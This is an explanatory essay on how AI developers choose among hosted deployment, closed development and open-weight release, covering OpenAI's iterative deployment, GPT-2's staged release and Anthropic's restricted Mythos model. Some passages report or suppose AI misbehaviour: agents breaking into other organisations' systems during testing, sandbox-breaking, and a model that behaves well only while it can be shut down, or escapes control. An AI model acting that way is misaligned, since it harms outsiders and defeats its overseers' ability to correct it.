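# Product deployment, closed development or open release: how AI developers disagree about the route to AGI

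## The three routes and how developers came to divide over them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Developers word the goal differently. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in its 2018 Charter as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Safe Superintelligence (SSI), a laboratory that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, aims further, at a superintelligence far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A developer pursuing either goal builds many weaker systems first and has to decide what to do with them.

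AI companies have taken three routes toward AGI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind mainly sell the public access to each generation of models, which they keep on computers they control. SSI sells nothing and plans to keep its work inside the laboratory until it has built safe superintelligence. Meta in the United States, and DeepSeek and Alibaba in China, became known in AI for publishing models that anyone could download. Supporters of each route have called the others reckless or self-serving, and the dispute is hard to follow without knowing exactly what a company keeps or gives away.

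### What is in the file

A modern AI model is a very large mathematical function. In a language model, the function takes text split into short pieces, or tokens, and computes a probability for every possible next token. A program picks one, adds it to the text and runs the function again. The output depends on the numbers inside the function, called weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI introduced in 2020, had 175 billion of them.

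Training sets those numbers, which start out random. A program feeds the model a stretch of text and looks up the probability p that the model assigned to the token that came next. The usual error score for that token is −log p, which is about 0.7 if p is one half and about 4.6 if p is one in a hundred. The program uses calculus to work out which way a small change to each weight would lower the score. It makes all these changes, then repeats the process on more text until the predictions are good. Further training on worked examples and human ratings turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Inference means running the finished model with its weights fixed.

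These stages differ greatly in cost. In a March 2024 comment to the NTIA, a US government agency studying open models, OpenAI (2024) referred to models that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to create. The finished model is a file. At two bytes per weight, GPT-3 takes up 350 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Running a model of that size takes several specialised chips, but anyone can rent those by the hour.

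Whoever holds a model's weights controls the model and can run it without anyone monitoring its use. They can also train it further (fine-tuning) with a tiny fraction of the original computing, including training it to stop refusing requests. Many of a commercial model's safeguards are programs separate from the weights that screen requests and answers, and a person with a private copy does not have to run them. OpenAI acknowledged to the NTIA that developers of open models may be unable to rely on such safeguards.

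### From internal use to open source

Release comes in degrees, and a developer gives up something at each one.

In closed development, a company keeps its models internal until it reaches AGI. Its staff use them for their own work, such as writing code or running the experiments that lead to the next model. The company can log every request and can retrain or delete a model without affecting customers, but it learns nothing from outside users. Every commercial model also spends some time in internal use before its release.

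Under restricted release, a developer gives chosen outsiders access to a model but keeps the weights. Anthropic gave about 150 organisations a preview of its Claude Mythos model from April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly* (2026). The developer knows who its users are, can set terms for each and can cut any of them off. It can also offer public and restricted versions of the same model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations with a legitimate need apply for Mythos. This arrangement works only because Anthropic runs every copy. When Fable's filters catch a high-risk request, a weaker Claude model answers it, according to Help Net Security's *Claude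 Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

Hosted access is open to anyone who signs up. The user types into an app, or writes software that calls the model through a programming interface (API). The model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can read the traffic (within its privacy promises), block a category of request, replace the model overnight, close an account or retire the product. As an example, OpenAI told the NTIA that it and Microsoft had found several state-linked hacking groups abusing GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, and that it had disrupted their operations. OpenAI argued that if the weights had been public, the same groups could have run the models on their own hardware without any contact with the developer. That is plainly true, but it is less clear how much the disruption achieved, since OpenAI did not say whether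 the groups found another tool.

A developer's control over a hosted model is also incomplete. It cannot take back an answer the model has already given, and it seldom sees what the user does next. A competitor can copy some of the model's ability by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them. AI companies call this distillation, and Help Net Security lists defence against it among Anthropic's concerns with its newest release.

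An open-weight release publishes the model's weights. From then on the developer can attach a licence, fix faults in the next version and take down its own download page, but it cannot see who runs the model or for what, or repair or recall the copies already out. The developer therefore has to take nearly all of its precautions before release, which is why OpenAI told the NTIA that testers of an open-weight model should first try modifying it in the ways a malicious user might, including by fine-tuning.

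A fully open-source release adds the training data and code to the weights, so outsiders can study what the model learned from and, with enough computing power, rebuild it. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, releases its OLMo models this way, but few large companies do. In press releases, developers often call a model "open source" when only its weights are public. The difference matters to researchers, but in either case the developer can monitor or withdraw almost nothing.

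Cautious developers give great weight to the fact that a company can withdraw hosted access in an afternoon but cannot take back open weights once it has released them. A company that starts with internal use can still move towards open weights whenever it likes, one stage at a time. Advocates of open release consider the same fact from the customer's side. They argue that a developer able to withdraw a model from criminals can also withdraw it from a hospital or small firm that depends on it.

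### From a promise of openness to a paid interface

OpenAI, now the best-known seller of hosted access, started out on the side of openness. Its founders announced it on 11 December 2015 as a non-profit that would strongly encourage its researchers to publish their papers and code, and would share any patents with the world. They did not mention the weights of finished models. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the announcement the same day, and in that version the founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". In the copy on the company's own site (OpenAI, 2015), the sentence now ends at "as possible". The omission is odd because critics accuse the company of abandoning its founding promise, and the word "safely" made that promise conditional.

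Within weeks, at least one founder, Sutskever, had privately said that the openness should be temporary. Someone had written to Elon Musk, a co-chair and funder, to warn that open-sourcing AI might increase the danger, and had attached a blog post on the subject. Musk passed the message on. UPI (2024) dates Sutskever's answer to 2 January 2016. In the fuller thread reposted by a GitHub user, sdan (2024), Sutskever first restates the blog post's worry that if AI ability rises in a sudden leap (a "hard takeoff"), and a safe system is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything would help an unscrupulous party with the most hardware build the unsafe one. He then wrote that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He explained that "open" meant everyone should benefit from the results, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk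 replied "Yup".

OpenAI (2024) published this exchange in March 2024, after Musk had sued the company, so it had good reason to choose emails that helped its case. In the body of its post, OpenAI cut the quotation short. VentureBeat printed the rest of the sentence, in which Sutskever called sharing everything the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". One email and a one-word reply are weak evidence of what the founders intended as a group, but the email does show that Sutskever, who ran OpenAI's research, saw openness partly as a way to hire people and expected it to end.

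OpenAI's public statements began to reflect this in 2018. Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, testified to the US Congress for OpenAI on 18 April of that year and attached its "recently published" Charter (Clark, 2018). In the Charter, OpenAI wrote that it still published most of its AI research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this in future. The exception was research on safety, policy and standards, which it expected would become more important to share.

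In 2019 OpenAI created a profit-seeking arm and released GPT-2 in stages, eventually publishing the full weights. It did not publish the weights of GPT-3, and in June 2020 it began selling access to the model through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of open-sourcing its models: the revenue would pay for research, safety work and policy work; the models were so large and expensive to run that few besides big companies could have used them if they were released; and OpenAI could respond to misuse, whereas access to an open model "cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

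Only the last reason OpenAI listed is about safety. The point about size was reasonable at the time but is weaker now, because other firms sell access to open-weight models by the token. OpenAI did act on the safety argument in 2020. It began with a private beta, reviewed each customer's application before it could go live, and cut off uses such as spam and harassment. Its reviewers asked how open-ended an application was, because OpenAI considered generating free-form text from arbitrary prompts especially easy to misuse.

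ChatGPT, which OpenAI opened to the public on 30 November 2022, was more or less that product. It produced free-form text from arbitrary prompts for anyone with an account. OpenAI still kept the weights private, but hosted access had changed from a vetted service for businesses into a mass consumer product, and rivals noticed. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* later called the release "a Rorschach test for many in the field". People who expected AGI to arrive as a sudden break saw the launch as a setback for safety, while those who expected a series of gradually stronger systems saw it as a chance to learn. That difference in expectation still underlies much of the disagreement over the routes.

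Meta moved in the opposite direction a few months later. In February 2023 it gave the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week somebody had posted the weights for public download without Meta's consent. Sharing a model's weights, even with selected people, is a much weaker form of restriction than sharing only access to the model. In July 2023 Meta published Llama 2 for anyone to download, under a licence that allowed most businesses to use it commercially. Meta has since changed course more than once. But with that release, developers everywhere had a capable model that they could run and alter themselves, and a large American company was backing open weights.

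The clearest example of the third route is SSI, which Sutskever founded in June 2024 after leaving OpenAI. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* quotes the company's website as promising "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Sutskever, who had argued in his 2016 email for sharing less of the science, now planned to release no intermediate products at all.

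### Where the developers stand in late 2026

Companies that released new models in autumn 2026 differed in how widely they first offered access. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper Sol on 17 November for paying ChatGPT users and for developers through the API, as Rojas (2026) reported in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*. Google released Gemini 4 Carbon more gradually. It first gave access to selected cybersecurity experts and planned to add trusted partners from its Fairwind Program, a defensive security scheme with 650 members, according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. On 10 November, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* that the model was open to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers.

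Meta used two routes within about two months. In August it set out to publish the weights of Muse Glimmer, according to *Meta to release new AI model's weights* (Sunil, 2026). In October it released Muse Wonder through its API and its coding tool, Muse Code. It also released Muse Wonder Full, which is available to Muse Code subscribers, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full*. According to KSL's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI*, Meta called the October models its most capable yet, and Wonder Full is the stronger one.

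The table lists these alongside the other developers. For DeepSeek, Mistral and Nvidia, it shows long-standing practice, with older releases as examples, rather than news from that autumn.

| Developer | Release | Who can use it | Other routes it has taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, November 2026 | Paying ChatGPT users; developers through the API | Published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025 |
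| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, November 2026 | Fable: all users. Mythos: mainly organisations that apply | Sent an earlier Mythos preview to about 150 organisations |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, November 2026 | Users of Google's apps and developer tools | Selected testers first for Carbon; open weights for its smaller Gemma models |
| Meta | Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, October 2026 | Wonder: developers and Muse Code users. Wonder Full: Muse Code subscribers | Open weights for Muse Glimmer, August 2026 |
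| xAI | Grok 4.7, 2026 | Users of its hosted service | Published the weights of older models, starting with Grok-1 in 2024 |
| SSI | None | Nobody outside the company | None |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025, is the best known | Anyone, by download | Also sells hosted access |
| Alibaba | Qwen4 Max, November 2026 | Customers who pay by the token | Open weights for many smaller Qwen models |
| Mistral | Mistral 7B, September 2023, was the first | Anyone, by download | Keeps some models for paying customers |
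| Nvidia | The Nemotron family | Anyone, by download, often with much of the training data | Earns its money from chips |

Hardly any company in the table keeps to a single route. In early 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" on open-sourcing its technology (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI published two open-weight models that August but went on selling its strongest models as a hosted service. Google similarly releases the weights of its Gemma models and offers Gemini as a hosted service. Even a single model can be at two stages at once. When Google made Gemini 4 Neon generally available, it promised a separate cybersecurity version for Fairwind's defenders, according to Mint's *Google launches Gemini 4 Neon with Carbon-level performance at 3x speed*.

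The companies disagree about how to treat their most capable models. In late 2026, nobody was publishing the weights of the most capable models in the field. Zvi, a blogger who reviews AI news every week, noted in November that the gap between open and closed models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's benchmarks was very large, and that no open model of Fable's class had yet appeared. Meta's choice with Muse Wonder suggests that open-weight developers would not necessarily publish such a model if they had one.

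Developers that sell hosted access also have to decide how much risk to accept, and OpenAI's limit has changed. OpenAI grades its models on a scale of dangerous ability that runs up to "critical". In 2024 it told the NTIA that it would not train a model at that level unless safeguards could bring the risk down to medium. It has since revised the scheme. Both GPT-6.2 models rate as critical in cybersecurity, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), and OpenAI sells them with wider monitoring and tighter filters. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol With Lower Astra API Rates* (2026) reported that those filters may get in the way of some legitimate security research. A developer can monitor and filter use in this way only while it keeps the weights.

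SSI looks unusual in having no commercial product, but it is not alone. Singh cites a count by The Economist of 29 new research laboratories in two years, of which fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial. Most of the rest are probably just young, whereas SSI has no product as a matter of policy. It therefore differs from OpenAI and the advocates of open weights mainly over what a developer should do with a new system when it is unsure of the consequences. SSI would keep the system in-house, OpenAI would offer it under supervision and watch what happens, and the firmest advocates of open weights would publish it unless somebody could show a specific harm.

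## The case for releasing products step by step

OpenAI follows a practice it calls iterative deployment, in which a developer releases increasingly capable systems one at a time, learns from how people use and abuse each one, and gives society time to adapt before the next. Many AI companies release models in series simply because they have something new to sell. OpenAI also claims that releasing models in series is the safest way to reach AGI.

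### OpenAI's argument

In its 2023 version of the argument, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI wrote that most expert predictions about AI had been wrong, which made it very hard to plan in a vacuum. A company that built AGI in private would have to get everything right on its first release. OpenAI wanted to minimise such "one shot to get it right" scenarios by deploying weaker systems first and correcting its mistakes as it went. Meanwhile, the public could learn what AI did well and badly, and governments could write rules, "while the stakes are relatively low". OpenAI added that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models, which is a reason to build strong models but not necessarily to sell them.

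In its 2025 statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI said it had once expected AGI to arrive at a single moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. If so, it wrote, a developer makes the next system safe by learning from the current one, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

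Laid out as premises, the argument runs:

1. AI ability grows through a series of systems, without one leap to AGI.
2. Each system resembles the next closely enough for its faults to give warning of the next one's.
3. Public use exposes faults that theory and laboratory tests miss.
4. People and institutions adapt to AI that they can see and use.

If all four hold, releasing today's system helps to make tomorrow's safer.

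Public use can reveal faults that testing misses, partly because users hold far more conversations than testers. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault that appears once in a million conversations. Testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a one per cent chance of seeing it, while a service with ten million conversations a day would produce it about ten times daily. Users also try things that no tester thought of. The developer still has to notice the fault and fix it, and this argument doesn't establish how reliably developers do so. Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* restated the similar claim about society, that people can prepare better for superintelligence, technically and politically, when they have concrete AIs to think about.

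People who expect discontinuous progress accept little of this argument. They think that one system may gain a decisive ability in a single step, such as the ability to improve itself without human help, and that the outcome will then depend on how that system behaves. In their view, watching millions of people use a chatbot beforehand would teach a company little about such a system. OpenAI agreed that in such a world developers could only practise "for the AGI moment", by handling today's systems with more caution than their abilities seem to call for.

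Continuous progress can still be fast. In 2023 OpenAI expected the transition to AGI to go "pretty quickly in the final stages", once AI could speed up its own development, and it thought a slower transition would be easier to make safe. By June 2026, Altman and Pachocki, in *Built for broad benefit*, expected AI systems doing AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. Engineers can learn a good deal from a three-week-old model if the next one is similar enough, but a parliament usually needs longer than three weeks to pass a law. If progress is fast but continuous, the engineering part of OpenAI's argument could therefore still hold, while society could lose most of the time it needs to adapt.

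### GPT-2 and the first staged release

OpenAI first released a language model in steps in 2019. It had trained the model, GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion weights, on text from eight million web pages. GPT-2 could continue a prompt with a page or more of coherent prose, though it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water. On 14 February, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it would withhold the full model's weights, training data and training code. It published a technical paper and a smaller version with about 124 million weights.

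OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate spam and abuse. It called its decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss it again in six months. It knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to talk. Sutskever, Clark and Dario Amodei, another future co-founder of Anthropic, helped write the announcement.

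Many academics thought the danger was overblown, and some suspected a publicity stunt, as Nolan (2025) recounted in *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*. Others defended the decision. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, a reply to a call for OpenAI to open-source the model, disputed the common assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

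In May, OpenAI published a version with 355 million weights and adopted the term "staged release" for its plan to publish larger and larger versions, pausing after each so people could study it and discuss its effects. It also gave selected researchers private access to the two largest versions. According to *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), the aim was to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt.

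In August, OpenAI published a version with 774 million weights and reported early results. Researchers at Cornell University had shown people news articles generated by GPT-2 and selected by a person. In one group, 72 per cent found them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real New York Times articles. OpenAI said such results made it more cautious. It had also spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 since February.

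Detecting the model's writing proved hard. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's text, but the company thought a working system might need 99.9 per cent accuracy or better. If one post in a hundred is machine-written, and a detector misjudges 5 per cent of both human and machine posts, it would correctly flag 95 posts out of 10,000 and wrongly flag 495. About five in six of its flags would be wrong.

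OpenAI published the full model in November. Readers in a Cornell study had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, only slightly above the 6.72 for the next-smaller version, so releasing it looked like a small step. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse, but acknowledged that it could not know of every threat.

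Most of these lessons came from studies by researchers, several of whom had private access to the model, and few came from public use. GPT-2 is therefore weak evidence that public use exposes faults that tests miss, but stronger evidence that a developer can pause between releases with few drawbacks. The pauses protected people only from versions not yet released, because OpenAI could not recall weights it had already published.

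### The quarrel with Brundage

In the 2025 statement, OpenAI presented its decision on GPT-2 as too cautious. It said it had treated weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" because it believed then that AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who had worked on the release and later headed OpenAI's policy research, disagreed. Nolan reported that he called the GPT-2 release "100% consistent" with iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step. Brundage wrote that none of this depended on thinking of AGI as discontinuous.

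The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage's account. OpenAI wrote then about spam, impersonation and fake news, and did not mention a sudden leap to AGI. It hoped to start a debate about publication rules that the field would need later, but it expected the dangers to grow over time. Brundage's "100%" is still too strong. OpenAI announced no stages in February, and according to MIT Technology Review, it changed from withholding the model to staged release in May. OpenAI had also already trained all four sizes, so what it learned could affect only when it released them. In iterative deployment, the lessons should also change how a company builds the next system.

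OpenAI has since moved towards Brundage's account. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) still called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced", but credited it with leading the company to discover iterative deployment. In a passage that Simon Willison quoted on his weblog, Clark also drew a lesson from the episode, warning against using imagined future risks to justify present policy, because their timing and severity are hard to predict.

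Brundage cared more about the burden of proof than about the history. He thought OpenAI was treating concerns as alarmist unless somebody had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, and that its attitude was "otherwise, just keep shipping". He called that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI. Under Altman's 2026 principles, OpenAI would err on the side of caution when uncertain and relax its constraints as evidence came in, which is closer to the burden of proof Brundage wanted.

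### The limits OpenAI sets

OpenAI has never promised to release everything. In 2023 it wrote that it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and harms of deployment shifted. In 2025 it said that if a model's risks outweighed its benefits, it could test the model in secure settings, deploy it in a constrained environment, or limit it to trusted users, as several developers did with their strongest models in 2026. It could also release things the AI had developed without releasing the AI itself. A company might, for instance, sell a drug that its model had designed.

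Each of these limits reduces what a developer can learn. Trusted users are unlikely to attempt the crimes that a company most needs to know about, and the public can't get used to a system they can't use. As models become more dangerous, iterative deployment provides less of the benefit OpenAI sees in it.

Altman gave the fullest recent statement of the doctrine in April 2026. He wrote that society needs to "contend with each successive level of AI capability", understand it and integrate it, which takes time and cannot happen in isolation. He gave the example of a model that made it easier to create a new pathogen. He argued that no AI laboratory could deal with that alone, so society would need defences that worked against any pathogen. He added that iterative deployment was only one of OpenAI's safety strategies, and that the company also had to make its systems safe.

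He defended the doctrine again at a New York Times conference on 18 November. According to 凤凰网's *奥特曼称AI安全与发展难两全* (2026), he said that facing reality was the only known way to make the technology safe. He also said that the incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems were lessons. The best known, the July attack on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, happened during testing, according to Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026). An AI agent with internet access can evidently harm outsiders before its developer has deployed it.

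Altman has become more cautious about pace. In September he told Axios that companies like his would have to slow their releases so that their controls could catch up. At the November event he said it would be "very bad" if the world treated the next four years like the last four, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*.

### When an error cannot be undone

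Developers who release products to learn from their mistakes have to make some mistakes in public. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that OpenAI was engaged in "reckless experimenting on the public". Altman's answer is that AI's benefits justify accepting some harm, according to *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"* (Stanciuc, 2026). That argument is defensible for harms that people can repair or compensate, but it doesn't work for irreversible ones.

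In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, Zvi Mowshowitz bases his objection on such harms. He supports iterative deployment for now, with proper precautions, although he thinks OpenAI does it mainly for business reasons. He expects AI to go through phase changes, points where the old precautions stop working or no longer match the new threats. Greater ability could both cause a model's safety training to fail and make that failure more dangerous. If the model then escaped its developer's control, the developer would learn an important lesson too late to use it.

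Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases often and changes little each time, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ greatly from their predecessors.

OpenAI's best reply is that keeping a system private only postpones the problem. Unless a developer never uses its AGI, it must eventually deploy the system in the world, and a company that has released nothing before will have no experience to draw on. If the final step allows no second try, developers have reason to make as many correctable mistakes as possible beforehand. OpenAI can also point to the limit it stated in *AI progress and recommendations*, that "obviously" nobody should deploy a superintelligent system without being able to align and control it robustly.

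The reply is strong against a company that plans a single large release, but small steps can still be dangerous. If each of 50 releases carried an independent one per cent chance of irreversible disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 40 per cent. For the risk to fall over time, the lessons from each release must reduce it by more than the next system's greater ability increases it.

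Whether early releases can warn a developer about later systems depends mostly on each system resembling the next. This resemblance is not essential while errors are reversible, because a company can withdraw a model that fails unexpectedly, find the cause and try again. Once an error could be final, the warning has to come from an earlier, weaker system that fails in a similar way. Steady growth in ability does not guarantee that such a system will exist. For example, if a model behaves well only while its developer can shut it down, every early release would go smoothly and mislead the company about the first model able to resist a shutdown.

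In 2025 OpenAI wrote that insights from earlier models were "useful but not definitive" for future systems and training methods. Such insights are enough to justify releasing a hosted model that the company can withdraw, but not a model whose first serious failure might leave no chance to correct it, and OpenAI does not say otherwise. Developers still have to recognise such a model in advance. Mowshowitz therefore thinks iterative deployment can be great only if developers use it partly "to figure out when to stop".

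In late November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed the beginnings of a stopping rule. It argued that developers should pass successive thresholds of ability only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, they would mainly have to show that they could still monitor their models. OpenAI wants all developers to share these standards so that the careful ones do not fall behind. To help set the thresholds, it suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p error score, so a model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain, on average, as someone choosing among ten equally likely tokens. But because perplexity is averaged over a great deal of ordinary text, it could improve smoothly while a model acquired one dangerous new ability. OpenAI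 did not say at what perplexity a developer would have to stop.

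## The case for selling products while holding back the strongest models

Anthropic also sells each generation of its Claude models, but it gives a different reason from OpenAI's. It believes that a developer worried about AI risk has to work with some of the most capable models of the day so that it can study the systems most likely to be dangerous, put pressure on its rivals and get governments to listen. Little of this depends on what the public does with the product. Anthropic can therefore keep its strongest model from the public for months without weakening its argument, but when OpenAI restricts access, it loses some of the learning that justifies its releases.

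### Why a cautious company builds strong models

The research part of the case comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company wrote that a major reason it existed was to do safety research on frontier models, and that smaller ones were not enough. Some of the worst problems, such as a model that successfully deceives people, may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models, including Constitutional AI, which trains a model to criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. Researchers also need to see how such methods perform as models grow, because they worry most about models that do not exist yet. Anthropic also expected that if large models are very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of it.

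That evidence would matter most if AI safety proved close to impossible. In that case, Anthropic saw its job as showing that safety methods had failed and warning the world, so that its institutions could stop anyone from building dangerous AI.

These are good reasons for someone careful to have access to frontier models, but a closed laboratory could run all the same experiments without selling the models. The case for selling also depends on the claims that sales help pay for computing and that a company with customers has more influence than one without.

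Anthropic admitted in a 2023 document that research meant to improve safety could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology, while too much caution would leave safety researchers studying outdated systems. In his note *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak found the document unpersuasive. He pointed out that the founders, funders and employees would all face enormous incentives to accelerate, and that Anthropic had not explained why they would resist. He also asked why other laboratories would take any notice of the safety work Anthropic published.

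### The race to the top

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top" in which Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, shows that a company can succeed while following it, and relies on something like market pressure to spread it to other laboratories (Amodei, 2026). He does not use the phrase to mean building safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

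The pressure comes partly through hiring. Many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some practice it was known for. Amodei asks candidates who accept to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in it. AI companies compete for a small number of researchers, so a manager who loses several for the same reason has a motive to act.

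According to Amodei, customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. A bank choosing between two equally good models, for instance, might prefer the one with better-documented safeguards. Published methods spread more directly, since a rival can read a paper and use the technique. Anthropic also publishes analyses of its models' risks, which Amodei thinks improve public oversight of the whole industry.

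Outsiders can't easily check the hiring story, because Amodei names neither the practices nor the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz likes the dynamic but worries that candidates may praise a practice mainly to show that they would fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false idea of its importance. Other signs of imitation are more visible. OpenAI matched Anthropic's promise to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Big Technology's *Anthropic's Mythos is Here. Is OpenAI's Spud Next?* reports that soon after Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April 2026, OpenAI officials said they would offer a new cybersecurity product only to a small group of partners. OpenAI may have been following Anthropic's example, or just responding to the same danger.

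Amodei has also supplied some evidence against his theory. In a 21 October reply on X to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he listed nine decisions that had hurt Anthropic commercially but made AI safer. One was to filter biology questions strictly, which competitors use against Anthropic by advertising their own looser filters. Another was to refuse to sell to companies controlled from China, even through third countries. As far as Amodei knew, no other frontier developer had done the same. Rivals seem more willing to copy practices that attract staff or reassure customers than practices that lose sales.

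Amodei concedes "a real tension" in the strategy. The leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, but its lead also accelerates the field. In a footnote he adds that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in the lead. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead. He argues that Anthropic draws its competitors into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to better safety, and he considers even Anthropic's safety standards woefully inadequate. Amodei's answer, from his October post, is that the strategy is "hugely more effective" at the frontier. The disagreement depends on how much influence a company would lose by staying slightly behind, which nobody has measured.

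Holding models back also uses up a developer's lead over its competitors. Amodei acknowledged, in remarks quoted in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, LessWrong writer CA23 (2026) thinks that Anthropic really plans to reach the most capable AI it can control and then pause, using its lead for safety research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month. If that is right, Anthropic could hold back only briefly at the point where restraint would matter most.

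### A hearing from governments

Anthropic has gained the attention of governments. Big Technology reported that after the company announced Mythos, the US Treasury and the Federal Reserve warned major banks about the model's abilities. *Anthropic's over-autonomy problem*, in Mint, reported that the company was also briefing the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. A company without such a model could have given regulators the same warning, but they would have had less reason to act on it.

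The regulation Anthropic asks for matters too. Amodei counts the company's support for SB 53, a Californian AI safety law, among its costly decisions. In June he called for governments to have the power to block model releases, and in November he extended this to models that companies use internally. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, agreed that governments should have this power, though he expected disputes over how to use it.

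In between, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the draft would have let only the Commerce Department go to court to stop a model. The danger also had to be imminent and involve either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or losses above $1 billion. Critics said the bill would also override parts of SB 53. Amodei told Calvin that Anthropic could have handled the matter better, and argued in his November essay that federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed. The episode weakens the claim that a safety-minded company's influence will reliably favour stronger rules.

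### Five decisions to hold back

Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It did not want to speed up progress in AI abilities, and tried to be careful about demonstrating them. By waiting, it gave up a chance to release a popular chatbot before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. By March 2023 Anthropic had begun to deploy Claude, explaining that the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. It was responding to its rivals' releases, and did not claim that Claude had become safer.

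Anthropic held back Mythos because of concerns about cyberattacks. Amodei says the company first had models of this class in February 2026. In April it announced that Mythos was too dangerous to release to the public and started Project Glasswing, a closed programme with roughly 50 partners, including Apple, Microsoft, Google, Nvidia, JPMorgan Chase and the security company CrowdStrike. TechSpot later counted about 150 organisations. Anthropic made models of this class generally available in June, once it had stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity.

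Amodei wrote in October that releasing the model to everyone at once would have been far more profitable, and that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He said the delay let many companies secure their systems before such models became widely available. He gave no figures for the lost revenue or for the flaws that partners fixed, and he accepted that Anthropic could have run the programme better. Mint reported in May that Anthropic's own staff had access to Mythos, so holding it back from outsiders did not necessarily slow work on the next model.

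The partners' head start was short. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in October, Anthropic said the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits. GLM-5.3 has open weights, so nobody can vet its users. By October, defenders in Project Glasswing had had Mythos for about six months, and everyone else had had the filtered public version for about four.

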